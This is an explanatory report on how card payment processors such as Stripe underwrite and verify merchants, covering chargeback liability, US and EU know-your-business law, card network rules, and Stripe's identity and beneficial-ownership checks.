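# How card payment processors approve, monitor and terminate merchants

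## How a card sale is paid and who bears the loss

A payment processor is a company, such as Stripe, PayPal or Adyen, that handles card payments for businesses. A business that wants to take cards (a merchant) needs a processor to accept it, because it cannot join a card network such as Visa or Mastercard directly. The processor works through a bank or licensed institution that belongs to the network. The processor decides whether to accept the merchant and on what terms, monitors its sales, and can close its account. Understanding most of these decisions requires knowing how money moves in a card sale and how long a customer can undo the sale after the merchant has the money.

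*Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, lists four parties to a Visa or Mastercard payment: the cardholder, the merchant, the issuer (the bank that gave the cardholder the card) and the acquirer (the bank or licensed institution that brings the merchant's sales into the network and is responsible to the network for them). The network sets the rules and routes messages and money between the two banks. The processor does some or all of the acquirer's work, either as the acquirer itself or under contract with one. American Express and Discover have traditionally each acted as both issuer and acquirer.

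### A sale of 100 dollars

Suppose a customer buys a lamp for 100 dollars from an online shop on a Monday. The shop's website passes the card details to the processor, which sends them through the acquirer and the network to the issuer, and the issuer approves or declines within seconds. In this step, called authorization, the issuer mainly checks that its customer's account is in good standing and under its limit, and that no one has reported the card stolen, so an approval is not evidence that the shop has a lamp to sell.

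The next step is clearing, in which the acquirer sends the final details of the sale to the issuer through the network. This usually happens within a day, according to Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023). No money has moved yet. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, says that before settlement only financial liability has shifted.

In settlement, the money moves in the opposite direction from the sale data. It goes from the issuer to the network, then to the acquirer, and finally to the merchant, often through the processor. In the US, the issuer pays the network over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's near-instant transfer system. The acquirer then usually pays the merchant through the ACH, a slower system that handles bank transfers in batches. The merchant typically has its money within a few days of the sale.

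It does not get to keep the full 100 dollars. Assume, for round numbers, that the shop pays 3 dollars in fees, of which 2 go to the issuer and the network and 1 stays with the acquirer and processor. The shop is left with 97. (Some acquirers pay out the full amount and collect their fee monthly. Mastercard (2026) allows either in its rules.)

With a credit card, the customer may well pay last, because the issuer bills the sale on the next statement, perhaps weeks after the shop received its 97 dollars. Acquirers pay selected merchants even earlier, before the network has paid the acquirer, and the OCC warns that this adds to the acquirer's risk.

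### The same sale in dispute

The shop spends the 97 dollars on advertising and the lamp never arrives. The customer first complains to the shop, as a credit card holder must, and goes to the issuer after getting no answer. The issuer can then open a dispute, or chargeback, which reverses the payment. A cardholder can also dispute a sale they never authorised, or one for the wrong amount.

Visa (2024) requires an issuer that has already billed a cardholder for a disputed sale to credit the cardholder before it starts the dispute. The issuer then bears the loss, but only briefly. When an issuer files a dispute on a Mastercard sale, the network automatically credits the issuer and debits the acquirer, before anyone has ruled on who is right.

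The acquirer can accept the loss or return the sale to the issuer with evidence, such as proof of delivery from the merchant. Mastercard calls this second presentment, and it moves the 100 dollars back. If the issuer is still not satisfied, it can escalate, in many cases through a stage called pre-arbitration. An acquirer that does not respond to a pre-arbitration case within 30 calendar days loses it and pays. The next stage is arbitration, where Mastercard's staff decide who pays. At this stage, failing to respond for 10 days counts only as a refusal. The staff can also charge filing fees and penalties for procedural mistakes, and the loser has 45 days to appeal.

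There is no proof that the lamp was delivered, so the acquirer ends up 100 dollars short. It recovers the money from the processor under their contract, and the processor recovers it from the shop by deducting it from the shop's next sales or debiting its bank account. If the acquirer deals with the shop directly, it collects from the shop itself. Either way, the shop must have further sales or money in its bank account for this to work. The table shows each party's position, excluding dispute fees and any refund of the original fees.

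| | After settlement | After the dispute, if the shop repays | After the dispute, if the shop cannot repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | −100 (and no lamp) | 0 | 0 |
| Issuer and network | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Acquirer and processor | +1 | +1 | −99 |
| Shop | +97 | −3 | +97 |

In the last column, the acquirer and processor lose 99 dollars on a sale that earned them 1, and they need another 99 good sales of the same size to break even. Real margins vary a lot, but the OCC describes merchant processing as a high-volume business with low profit margins, which is why a bad merchant is so expensive.

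How the processor and the acquirer split the 99 dollars depends on their contract and on who is solvent. A processor that has promised to cover its merchants' losses pays first. If it cannot, the acquirer bears the loss, because the network holds the acquirer liable whatever its contractors have promised. The OCC notes that many of the most serious losses at banks came from merchants that outside sales firms had signed up, even where those firms had agreed by contract to cover the losses.

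All this can happen long after the sale. US federal rules give a credit card customer 60 days from receiving the statement to report a dispute, and the networks often allow more:

- **Mastercard.** Fraud disputes can open until 120 days after the transaction, according to Elavon's *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes*, a guide from a large acquirer. payabl., a payments company, gives the same 120 days for most other disputes and 90 days for those about authorization, with 45 days for the merchant's side to respond.
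- **Visa.** The usual limit is also 120 days, but the clock can start at the expected delivery date, and in some cases of delayed delivery a dispute can come up to 540 days later. The acquirer then has 30 days to respond, and merchants get less. These figures come from Chargeflow, which sells dispute software, and the networks revise their limits often enough that a merchant should check the current rulebook.

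The OCC's handbook puts the acquirer's exposure at up to 180 days. That is a fair estimate for a shop that ships the same week, but it is probably too short for a merchant that sells holidays many months in advance.

### Why processors examine merchants

A processor that pays the shop 97 dollars on Thursday for a lamp that may never arrive has, in effect, lent the shop that money. The OCC likewise notes that although processing a card sale is technically not an extension of credit, the acquiring bank is relying on the merchant's creditworthiness.

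The networks do not let the acquirer avoid this position. Mastercard holds the acquirer responsible, to Mastercard and to the other banks in the network, for any merchant's failure to follow Mastercard's rules. Visa likewise imposes its penalties on the acquirer. The acquirer may pass the cost on to the merchant, but Visa forbids it to tell the merchant that Visa penalised the merchant directly.

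Disputes are rare on average. Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026) reports that Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025. Visa processed 281.3 billion transactions in the year to September 2026. The two periods only partly overlap, but that is about four disputes per 10,000 transactions, which an ordinary merchant covers from the next day's sales without much trouble.

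These losses are dangerous because they are concentrated in a few merchants and arrive together. A travel seller that takes 200,000 dollars a month and delivers three months later has about 600,000 dollars of undelivered sales at any moment. If it goes bankrupt, its customers can dispute all of those sales at roughly the same time, and there are no new sales to deduct them from. Fraud can cause similarly sudden losses for the acquirer. The OCC writes that disputes from one fraudulent merchant, or a group of them, can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, and that such losses can use up a bank's earnings and capital within days.

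Processors examine merchants more because of this exposure than because of any statute. The law does require some checks, particularly on identity and sanctions, whether or not the processor could lose money. But the concern about credit is older than much of that law. OCC (1992) called customer chargebacks the primary risk in dealing with merchants nine years before the USA PATRIOT Act, which created the modern duty of US banks to verify their customers' identities.

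The card networks also oversee how acquirers manage the risk that a merchant fails. Visa can require an acquirer to explain, within five business days, how it underwrites merchants (judges how much it could lose on them, and on what terms to accept them), what its current exposure is, what collateral it holds, and how it protects itself if a merchant fails. An acquirer needs Mastercard's written consent before taking on a new airline, cruise line or travel agency whose customers mostly pay well in advance. Cruise lines are on that list because they hold a lot of customers' money long before the ship sails, not because they are suspected of hiding their owners.

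A processor's motive for checking merchants is mainly financial. If it has 99 dollars at risk, it wants to know whether it can get the money back. It has reason to care who owns the shop, since it may need to collect from the owner, and a known fraudster is more likely to cause losses. But a merchant that delivers at once, draws few disputes and keeps a healthy balance with the processor is a good risk almost regardless of who owns it. Credit exposure therefore gives processors a strong reason to look at a merchant's finances and trading record, and a weaker one to establish that a real, reachable person stands behind the account.

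### Three ways to take cards

Who examines the merchant, and who loses first, depends on how the merchant reaches the network.

A merchant can sign an agreement directly with an acquirer, which reviews the merchant and gives it its own account. If the merchant cannot cover a dispute, the acquirer bears the loss.

A payment facilitator is a processor that has its own agreement with an acquirer. It signs up sponsored merchants under that agreement, so they don't need a separate one at the start. The facilitator normally checks the merchant and takes the first loss, but the acquirer remains responsible to the network for both the facilitator and the merchant.

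A **merchant of record** is a company that resells a supplier's product in its own name and is the legal seller on the card payment. Disputes therefore go to the merchant of record, which has to recover the money from the supplier under their contract.

Large processors do not fit neatly into one of these groups. Adyen has a European banking licence and is itself the acquirer in its main markets, so most of its merchants belong to the first group. PayPal has generally signed sellers up on its own terms and reached the card networks through partner banks, so it is closer to the second.

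Stripe started in the second group but is moving out of it. In July 2025 the state of Georgia approved its application for a special bank charter for acquirers, according to *Georgia approves Stripe application to form MALPB* (2025) from ICBA, a US association of community banks. The charter lets Stripe join Visa and Mastercard directly and process payments without a sponsoring bank, but not carry on general banking. PYMNTS's *Payments Firms Put Georgia’s Limited Purpose Bank Charter to Work* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Stripe was using the charter in its US business, as were the processors Fiserv and Checkout.com. It also notes that a company can acquire directly in one part of its business and use sponsor banks in others. Where Stripe is its own acquirer, no sponsoring bank absorbs a loss that Stripe cannot pay.

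### The order of the work

In all three arrangements, whoever stands to lose the money does roughly the same work on a merchant, and in roughly the same order:

1. **Identify** the business and the people who own, run and represent it.
2. **Underwrite** it.
3. **Approve** it, perhaps on condition that the processor holds back part of its sales as a reserve.
4. **Monitor** its sales, including the ratio of disputes to sales.
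5. **Restrict** it if something looks wrong, for instance by delaying its payouts.
6. **Terminate** the account if that does not help.
7. **List** the merchant, where the network's criteria apply, on MATCH, Mastercard's database of terminated merchants and their owners.

These steps don't always happen in order. Payment facilitators in particular often let a merchant start selling within minutes and finish the first two steps afterwards, when some of the money may already have been paid out.

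## What the law and the card networks require a processor to check

A processor may ask who owns a new merchant because the law requires it, because the processor's contract with its bank or a card network's rules (also a contract) require it, or because the processor wants to know before risking its money. Processors often tell merchants that regulations require the question, but this is only sometimes true. The source of the requirement matters because a government can fine a processor for breaking a law, but only the network can penalise a breach of its rules, which it can change at any time.

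Know-your-business checks involve collecting and verifying facts about a business customer and the people who own, run and represent it. US law places most of these checks on banks and very few on processors.

### The US exemption for payment processors

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, applies to a list of financial businesses that includes money transmitters, which accept money from one person and pass it to another. Money transmitters must register with FinCEN (the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network), run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions. FinCEN's regulations exclude payment processors from the definition of a money transmitter, even though card processors also take money from one party and pass it to another (31 CFR 1010.100(ff)(5)(ii)(B)).

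FinCEN's *Application of Money Services Business Regulations* (2014), a ruling on one company's request, gives four conditions for the exemption:

1. The company helps people buy goods or services, or pay bills for them. Sending money as a service in itself does not count.
2. It works through clearance and settlement systems that admit only financial institutions regulated under the Bank Secrecy Act.
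3. It provides the service under a formal agreement.
4. That agreement is at least with the seller or creditor who receives the money.

The company in the ruling collected pledged donations, mostly for religious and non-profit organisations. FinCEN could not tell whether the company met the condition about settlement systems, because the company's letter did not explain how it paid those organisations. Collecting the money through the card networks and the ACH was acceptable, but the company would have lost its exemption if it paid the organisations some other way, such as by money order.

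An ordinary card processor that pays its merchants by bank transfer should meet all four conditions easily. None of them concerns who the merchants are, so a processor with signed agreements could qualify without knowing who owns any of its merchants.

FinCEN applies the exemption only to companies that act solely as payment processors. A company that also offers wallets or transfers between individuals has to register for those services, as PayPal has. States also have their own money transmission laws and exemptions.

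### What US banks must check

FinCEN's customer due diligence rule (31 CFR 1010.230) is the main US requirement to find out who owns a business customer. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists the institutions the rule covers: banks, mutual funds, securities brokers and dealers, and two kinds of commodities firm. Money transmitters are not on the list, so the rule does not cover even a processor that loses its exemption.

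A covered bank has to identify its customers and the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts, and verify their identities. It also has to understand what each account is for and monitor it so that it can report suspicious transactions.

Under the rule, a company's beneficial owners are everyone who owns 25 percent or more of it, directly or through other companies, and one person who controls it, such as the chief executive. Suppose Ana owns 40 percent of a lamp shop and a holding company owns the other 60. Ben owns half of the holding company, which gives him 30 percent of the shop, and Carla and Dev own a quarter each, which gives them 15 percent each. The bank must identify Ana, Ben and whoever runs the shop, who may also be Ana. If five people owned 20 percent each, the bank would only have to identify the person who controls the shop. Every company covered by the rule therefore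 has to name at least one person, who may own none of it.

The bank must verify that this person exists and is who they claim to be. It may take the customer's word that they own or control the company, unless it knows of something that casts reasonable doubt on that. A company can therefore pass this check by naming a real person with a real passport who has nothing to do with running it.

A bank behind a processor may never deal with the merchants at all. The US bank regulators' joint examination manual treats the processor as the bank's customer and warns that processors generally have no anti-money-laundering duties. It advises the bank to review the processor's standards for accepting merchants and to find out its main merchants' names, locations, lines of business and sales volumes. It also advises the bank to confirm, itself or through the processor, that these merchants are legitimate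 businesses. The manual is guidance, not law, but regulators can take action against a bank that oversees its processors badly. Banks therefore write these checks into their contracts with processors, so a processor exempt from anti-money-laundering duties often ends up doing much of the bank's checking.

### What changed on ownership in 2025 and 2026

Two sets of US ownership rules changed in these years, and people often confuse them.

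The Corporate Transparency Act required most small US companies to report their owners to the government. FinCEN exempted US companies in March 2025. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the data it had already received, according to Newsroom America. Foreign entities must still report their foreign owners.

The bank's own duty to ask about owners survives in a lighter form. FinCEN used to require a bank to identify a company's owners every time the company opened another account. Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) describes an order of 13 February 2026 that limits this to three occasions:

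- when the company first opens an account
- when new facts cast reasonable doubt on what the bank was told earlier
- when the bank's own risk procedures call for it

On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. It would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number when they identify an owner. The proposal is open for comment until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale thinks there is little value in collecting the same facts repeatedly, but advises banks to be careful with the immigration questions, since Congress, states or a later administration may examine how banks justified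 asking them.

Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, points out that the government is rewriting the rules on how banks check company ownership, after dropping most ownership reporting by US companies. Banks have no federal record they can use to check what a US company says about its owners, and most states don't ask for owners' names when they register a company, so the merchant's own statement is often the main evidence.

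### Sanctions

US sanctions law binds every US company and individual, including payment processors. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose civil penalties even on a company that did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. The law mostly bans such dealings without prescribing how to avoid them, but processors screen names against sanctions lists because there is no other practical way to comply.

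Mastercard's rules require every acquirer, wherever it is, to screen its merchants against US, EU and UN sanctions lists when it signs them up and continually afterwards. An acquirer in Brazil therefore has to screen against the US list under its contract, whether or not US law applies to it.

Both OFAC and Mastercard treat a company as off limits if sanctioned parties together own 50 percent or more of it. If three sanctioned people each own 20 percent of a merchant, their combined stake is 60 percent, so the processor may not deal with it. But the due diligence rule for banks covers only owners with at least 25 percent, so a bank that asked only for those owners would not learn the three people's names.

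### Processors that become banks

Mastercard admits financial institutions to its network only if a government authority regulates and supervises them. It may set separate criteria for other applicants. Most US processors had no such supervisor, so they relied on sponsoring banks.

Stripe and others now use Georgia's merchant acquirer limited purpose bank charter, which makes the state's banking department their regulator. Georgia created the charter in 2012, and Fiserv became the first company approved for one in 2024.

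The charter probably also changes the holder's legal duties. The Bank Secrecy Act regulations define a bank to include an organisation that a state charters under its banking laws and supervises as a bank. On that reading, a processor that acquires through a Georgia charter would itself have to follow the customer due diligence rule, whereas before it did these checks because its sponsor required them. It would also lose the processor exemption for that business.

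Congress is considering whether to create a federal charter for companies that process payments but neither take deposits nor make loans. PYMNTS's *Stripe, Banks Tell Congress Payment Rules No Longer Fit Modern Commerce* (2026) reports that witnesses at a House hearing in June 2026 disagreed sharply about how much supervision should come with the charter.

### The EU and the UK

In the EU and the UK, acquiring card payments is a regulated service, so a company needs a licence to do it, as a bank, a payment institution or an electronic money institution. Anti-money-laundering law applies to every holder of such a licence. Neither the EU nor the UK has an equivalent of FinCEN's exemption for a processor that handles merchants' money in this way, although a company that supplies only software and never holds the money can fall outside the rules.

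A licensed processor such as Adyen has a legal duty, independent of Mastercard's and Visa's rules, to identify the merchant and its beneficial owners, understand the business, monitor it and report suspicions. It must also take reasonable steps to understand the merchant's ownership and control, which goes further than the US rule. In the UK, it must tell Companies House, the company register, about material differences between the register and its own findings.

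The EU currently sets its requirements in a directive, which each member state turns into national law. Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will replace most of these rules from 10 July 2027 and apply directly, so a processor licensed in Ireland and one licensed in the Netherlands will follow the same text.

The ownership threshold will also change slightly, from *more than* 25 percent under the directive to 25 percent *or more* under the regulation. Four equal partners in a company don't count as owners under the current test, but all four will under the new one. The European Commission will be able to set a lower threshold for riskier kinds of company, normally 15 percent at most. The UK still uses more than 25 percent, and the US already uses 25 percent or more.

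If a processor cannot find any beneficial owner, it will have to record that and identify the company's senior managers instead. It will also have to update its information on each customer at least every five years, or every year for high-risk customers. Nominees, who hold shares or directorships on someone else's behalf, will have to disclose whom they act for. That duty depends on the nominee's honesty, so it will probably do more to expose ordinary arrangements than criminal ones.

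### What Mastercard requires

The network rules apply alongside these laws. As a condition of its licence, every Mastercard acquirer must have a written anti-money-laundering programme covering customer identification, monitoring, record-keeping, risk assessment, staff training and independent audits. Mastercard can have the programme examined at the acquirer's expense and suspend the licence if the programme is inadequate.

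Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) sets out the checks on each new merchant in section 7.1.1. The acquirer must make sure that it or its payment facilitator does the following:

- **Identity.** Collect information about the business and each of its principal owners "as necessary or appropriate", verify that it is true, and screen for sanctions.
- **Location and lawfulness.** Confirm that the business is located, and operating legally, in a territory where the acquirer has a licence.
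- **MATCH.** Query the database, now called MATCH Pro, and include the web address of any merchant that sells online.
- **Names.** Check that the merchant's name does not belong to another company, which a scammer might be impersonating, and that the merchant uses its registered name consistently in payment messages.
- **Fraud controls.** Set limits and alerts that suit the business.
- **Category.** Assign the merchant category code, a four-digit number for the line of business, that describes it most accurately.
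- **Data access.** If the merchant charges customers who fail to cancel, as after a free trial, find out which of its service providers can see card data and make sure they are registered.

Mastercard's identity requirement is looser than the US bank rule in that it sets no percentage for a principal owner and lets the acquirer decide what information it needs. But it is stricter about verification, because the acquirer must verify whatever it collects, including a merchant's statement about its owners.

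The same manual requires acquirers to keep their records on a merchant for at least two years after the agreement ends. According to the manual, these records may include credit reports, bank statements, references, supplier invoices, and a signed inspection report with photographs of the premises. An acquirer only has to keep the records it has. The list does not require it to carry out each check, and many online merchants are never inspected.

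An acquirer must repeat the screening if the merchant changes owners, country or line of business, or if the acquirer suspects a change of owner or a breach of certain Mastercard fraud and dispute programmes.

If Mastercard finds that an acquirer's screening falls short, the acquirer has 30 days to fix it. After that Mastercard may charge up to 100,000 dollars for each further 30 days, with a maximum of 500,000 dollars in any 12 months. An acquirer that did nothing would reach the maximum 180 days after the notice, and could ignore the problem for the rest of the year at no further charge. (It would still have to accept disputes over fraudulent sales, which could cost it a lot more.)

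The penalty for not querying MATCH is up to 5,000 dollars per missed query, and the manual states no maximum total. If a day-long software failure led a facilitator to approve 1,000 merchants without a query, the penalty could reach 5 million dollars. This gives a high-volume processor a strong reason to automate the query, but the penalty does not cover how carefully anyone reads the result.

Mastercard tightened these requirements in 2026. *How to stop the scammers behind the storefronts* (Hyman, 2026), written for Mastercard, says that from July acquirers and facilitators must start an investigation within 72 hours of signs of a scam reaching a set level. If they confirm the scam, they must stop the merchant from taking Mastercard payments. Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* adds that new merchants must now pass two scans before their first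 sale, one of their website's content and one for transaction laundering, the running of one business's card sales through an account approved for another. Cartis sells payment services, so an acquirer should confirm the details in the current rules.

Other checks are recommended but not required. For example, Mastercard (2025) suggests in a best-practice guide that acquirers verify a merchant's business model and past card processing.

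### What Visa requires

The Visa Acceptance Risk Standards, which replaced Visa's Global Acquirer Risk Standards, set out the acquirer's detailed duties to oversee merchants and facilitators. Visa's main rulebook also has a section on money laundering.

A Visa risk guide for payment facilitators and marketplaces sets three standards for accepting a merchant. The merchant must be financially responsible, must not harm the Visa payment system, and must operate in an allowed jurisdiction. Unlike Visa's standards, Mastercard's list has no item on whether the merchant can pay its debts. Mastercard leaves that to what it calls good commercial banking practice.

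Visa also has a terminated-merchant database, the Visa Merchant Screening Service. Acquirers can use it to check whether any other acquirer has terminated a merchant for one of a defined set of reasons, and Visa lets approved acquirers connect their software to it directly. A consultancy's article, *New Requirement for Checking the Terminated Merchant File Reporting*, reports that Visa now requires acquirers to run a terminated-merchant check before taking on a merchant, and warns that this may delay some merchants' first sales.

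### Law, contract and caution compared

The table sorts the checks by the source of the requirement. "Regulated institutions" means US banks, probably including processors with a Georgia charter, and licensed acquirers in the EU and the UK. For an exempt US processor, only the sanctions row is based on federal law that binds it directly. It does the other checks because its contracts require them or to avoid losses.

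| Check | Statute or regulation | Network contract | The processor's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the business | Regulated institutions | Mastercard and Visa | Which documents to accept |
| Identify the owners | Regulated institutions, usually from about 25% | Mastercard, for "principal owners" | Whether to ask about smaller owners |
| Avoid sanctioned parties | Everyone | Mastercard, which requires screening | How close a name match to investigate |
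| Confirm location and lawful business | Partly: regulated institutions must understand the customer's business | Mastercard and Visa | Whether to visit |
| Query a terminated-merchant database | None | Mastercard and Visa | Whether to accept a merchant it finds there |
| Check the trading name | None | Mastercard | How widely to search |
| Assign a category code | None | Mastercard and Visa | Very little |
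| Set fraud controls | Partly: regulated institutions must monitor for suspicious transactions | Mastercard | Where to set most limits |
| Judge whether the merchant can cover its disputes | None for exempt processors; supervisors expect it of US banks | Visa | How much risk to take, and on what terms |
| Get credit reports, references or bank statements | None specifically | Mastercard requires only that acquirers keep them | Almost everything |

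## Identifying the business, its representative and its owners

A processor that identifies a merchant has to establish four separate facts:

- The company exists.
- The person named in the application exists.
- The applicant is that person.
- That person may act for the company.

The business's details, the representative's identity and the owners' consent can each be genuine when the others are not. An applicant can enter the details of a real company they have no connection to. A shop's bookkeeper can prove who she is while opening an account that the owners never agreed to.

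The usual checks are much better at establishing the first two facts than the last two. Suppose, for example, that Ana opens a Stripe account for the lamp shop, a US limited liability company (LLC) that she manages and owns with several other people. According to Stripe's *Identity verification for connected accounts*, Stripe first tries to confirm the information the applicant typed in, and may ask for a government identity document or proof of address if that is not enough. The requirements depend on factors including the country, the company's legal structure and the level of risk.

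### The company

Ana enters the shop's legal name, address and employer identification number (EIN), the tax number that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues to businesses. Stripe compares the name and number with IRS records. Stripe's *IRS documentation must match business name and tax ID number (TIN)* says that they must match exactly, in some cases down to capital letters and punctuation. PayPal makes the same comparison but seems less strict. Its *Why did my US Tax Identification Number (TIN) fail verification?* says that a missing period or capital letter would not cause a mismatch.

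If a business's name and tax ID number don't match IRS records, Stripe accepts an IRS letter showing both. New companies may need this letter because the IRS takes three to four weeks on average to update its database, according to Stripe's *Newly-issued US tax ID number (TIN) not verifying*. PayPal asks for an equivalent of Form W-9, on which the business states its own number. An IRS letter is better evidence, although Stripe sees only an uploaded copy.

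A match shows that the IRS issued this number to a business with this name, which is good evidence that the company exists or once existed. It does not show that the company is still in good standing with the state that registered it. It also does not show that Ana is connected to the company, because businesses routinely give their tax numbers to customers and banks.

Many LLCs with one owner use the owner's Social Security number for tax. Stripe's *Acceptable verification documents by country* says Stripe checks that number against the individual owner, not the business name. A match therefore shows that the owner exists but does not confirm the LLC.

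The business address is weaker evidence. If Stripe asks for a company document, the address on it normally has to match the one Ana entered. But a company can register at the office of an agent that serves thousands of others, so a correct address may not be where the company operates. In November 2026, Stripe began asking companies in Singapore for their registered address, main place of business and place of administration. Stripe's *Upcoming requirements updates* describes checking only the registered address against government records.

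Stripe also checks the shop's website. In the US, the site must be reachable and complete, and its business information must match what Ana entered. The name that will appear on customers' card statements must resemble the business name or web address. These checks catch careless applications and some false ones, but they don't show that Ana controls the site or that the shop has lamps to sell.

Finally, the shop links a bank account for its payouts. Stripe's general terms of November 2025 require the merchant to be the named account holder. Stripe's *Verify your bank account ownership* says a bank statement or voided check is usually enough proof. An LLC with several owners needs an account in the company's name, while a single-owner LLC can use one in its representative's name.

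A company bank account is probably the most useful evidence in the US application, because a US bank should have identified the company and its owners before opening it. It also makes impersonation harder, because someone who opens a Stripe account in another company's name still needs a bank account in that name to receive the money. But a voided check does not show that Ana is authorized to withdraw money from the account, or how carefully the bank verified the company and its owners.

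### The representative

The account representative is the person responsible for creating and maintaining the account, according to Stripe's *Standard accounts guide*. Ana gives her name, her date of birth and the last four digits of her Social Security number, or of the taxpayer number the IRS issues to people who cannot get one. If Stripe cannot find her full number from these details, she has to provide all nine digits. A representative who lives outside the US gives a national identity number or a document. Stripe accepts only a passport as proof of identity from someone who lives outside the account's country.

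A successful match proves only that a person with these details exists. A relative, an employer or a buyer of stolen data could enter Ana's details and get the same result.

An identity document adds a little assurance that the applicant is who they claim to be. Stripe asks for the original, unprocessed picture of a photo identity document and rejects screenshots, cropped images and black-and-white copies. This makes a doctored image harder to submit, but someone else could still submit a genuine picture of Ana's passport.

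A selfie check is the first step that tests whether the applicant is the person shown in the identity document. In Stripe's version, Stripe Identity, the applicant photographs the document and then their own face. The software compares the two faces, and a liveness check tests whether the camera is pointed at a real person rather than, for example, a printed photo.

In the US this is a fallback, so Ana may open the account without showing her face if her typed details match. In Brazil, every representative must pass a liveness check, be an adult resident and have a Brazilian taxpayer number. Stripe looks up the number's status and immediately disables the account if the government lists the person as dead.

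None of this shows that Ana may act for the shop. In the US, whoever accepts Stripe's terms for a company states that they have full authority to bind it, but that statement doesn't verify their authority. Accepting the terms binds the company, not Ana. The terms bind the representative personally if the business is a sole proprietorship, or if the representative is an adult added because the account holder is a minor (Stripe allows account holders from the age of 13). Stripe could probably sue Ana if she lied about her authority, but an honest representative does not take on the company's debts by signing up.

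Stripe checks authority more seriously in some other countries:

- **India.** The company can provide a board resolution signed by a director, a power of attorney, or a letter authorising the representative to operate the account.
- **Singapore.** Stripe must verify that the representative holds a position of authority. An applicant who doesn't may have to invite an officer of the company, who joins the account and completes the verification personally, according to a help page, Stripe's *Singapore*. For charities and nonprofits, Stripe's *2025 updates to Singapore verification requirements* allows a letter signed by a director or key executive on the public register.
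- **Brazil.** Stripe looks for the representative's name in the national company register. If the name is not there, the representative can submit a declaration of authority, which Stripe records with the date and the internet address it came from.

The Brazilian fallback is weak because it lets the person whose authority is in doubt vouch for that authority. A letter from a second officer is better, since faking one takes an accomplice or a forged signature. Stripe's *Business verification requirements for government entities* says that someone other than the representative must sign the authorisation letter.

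### Owners and executives

A US application also has to identify the people who own or control the company. Stripe's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements* asks most private companies to name everyone who owns 25 percent or more and one person with "significant control". The page says US law requires all payment processors to enforce this, but exempt processors take on the duty only by contract.

In an LLC, the managing member can be the person with control, so Ana can be the representative, an owner and the person with control.

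Indirect stakes count too. Stripe's *Requests for additional business information* gives an example in which a person owns 60 percent of company A, which owns 50 percent of company B:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

If B is the merchant, it must name this person under a 25 percent test.

Suppose Erin owns the other 40 percent of A. Her indirect share of B is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20 percent, so B does not have to name her as an owner. If she also owns 10 percent of B directly, her stakes add up to 30 percent and B must name her, even though neither stake alone would require it.

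Multiplying ownership shares through a chain of companies does not work for the 50 percent rule on sanctions. If a person on the sanctions list owns 60 percent of company A, A is blocked. If A owns half of company B, B is blocked too, even though multiplication puts that person's share of B at only 30 percent.

Stripe does less to verify US owners than to verify the representative. Its page on beneficial ownership lists a Social Security number among the details processors must collect for each US owner. But Stripe's *Business Rep/Owner Tax ID requirements for US Companies* explains that owners don't have to give the last four digits until the account has processed 500,000 dollars in total. Before then, Stripe may have little more on an owner than the name, date of birth and address that Ana typed in.

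In several countries, Stripe checks a merchant's list of owners against the national business registry, and a mismatch might affect the merchant's ability to take payments or receive payouts, according to Stripe's *Company beneficial ownership and director requirement*. In Singapore, Stripe also tries to find the owners in government records and fill in their names. No such federal register is available in the US, so Stripe may have nothing to compare Ana's list with.

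### When nobody owns 25 percent

Many companies have no owner above the threshold, and nonprofits usually have no owners. In these cases, the rules require identifying the people who manage the organisation instead. The table shows whom an ordinary private company or a nonprofit has to name, based on the US bank rule and Stripe's requirements outside the US.

| Place | Company with large owners | Company without them | Nonprofit |
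|---|---|---|---|
| US | Owners from 25%, and one person with control | The person with control | The person with control, if incorporated |
| EU | Owners above 25% | Directors | Directors |
| UK | Owners above 25%, and directors | Directors | Directors |
| Singapore | Owners from 25% | Directors | Directors and key executives |
| Brazil | Owners above 25% | Directors | Directors |

If a US company has no owners to name, it doesn't have to name anyone in their place, because it already names a person with control. In the EU, the company names its directors instead, and must still declare that it has no owners to name. Stripe's definition of a director in Europe includes senior managers who are not on the board.

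Falling back on managers can hide an owner. In Brazil, Stripe allows a company to provide directors if all its shareholders are other companies. People usually own those companies somewhere up the chain, and the directors may be their employees. (Stripe also has an attestation form for the owners of layered companies, which is more informative if the applicant fills it in honestly.)

A person can also control a company without owning much of it, for instance through special voting rights. Under Singapore's 2026 rules, Stripe reads a company's constitution for anyone with significant powers, unless the company uses the government's model constitution. The company must add those people as beneficial owners.

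Owners are harder to identify when a trust is involved, because one person manages the property for the benefit of others. Under the US bank rule, if a trust owns 25 percent or more of a company, the trustee counts as the owner. A beneficiary could therefore receive all the trust's income from the company without appearing in the application. European rules cover more of the people involved, including whoever set up the trust and those who benefit from it.

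Publicly traded companies and government bodies can apply for an exemption from naming owners. Stripe reasons that other regulations already cover the ownership of listed companies.

### Stripe's 2026 changes in Europe

In 2026 Stripe tightened its checks in 33 European countries, including the UK and every EU member, to meet the requirements of its regulators, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Central Bank of Ireland. The rules took effect for new merchants in April and May, and existing merchants had deadlines between July and October.

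The representative's identity now has to pass a stricter check. Stripe first tries to match the typed details. If that fails, Stripe's *2026 updates to verification requirements in Europe* gives the person three options:

1. complete a selfie check
2. correct the details, with a national identity number in the ten countries where Stripe can use one
3. upload two documents, one proving identity and the other a home address

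As in the US, a representative whose typed details match at the first attempt may never have to take a selfie.

The larger change is that Stripe now has to verify the relationship of owners and directors to the company. The easiest way is to match their names and the company's details with data from an outside provider. If the provider has no usable record, the company can upload an official document that shows its owners or directors. The last option is a signed attestation on Stripe's template.

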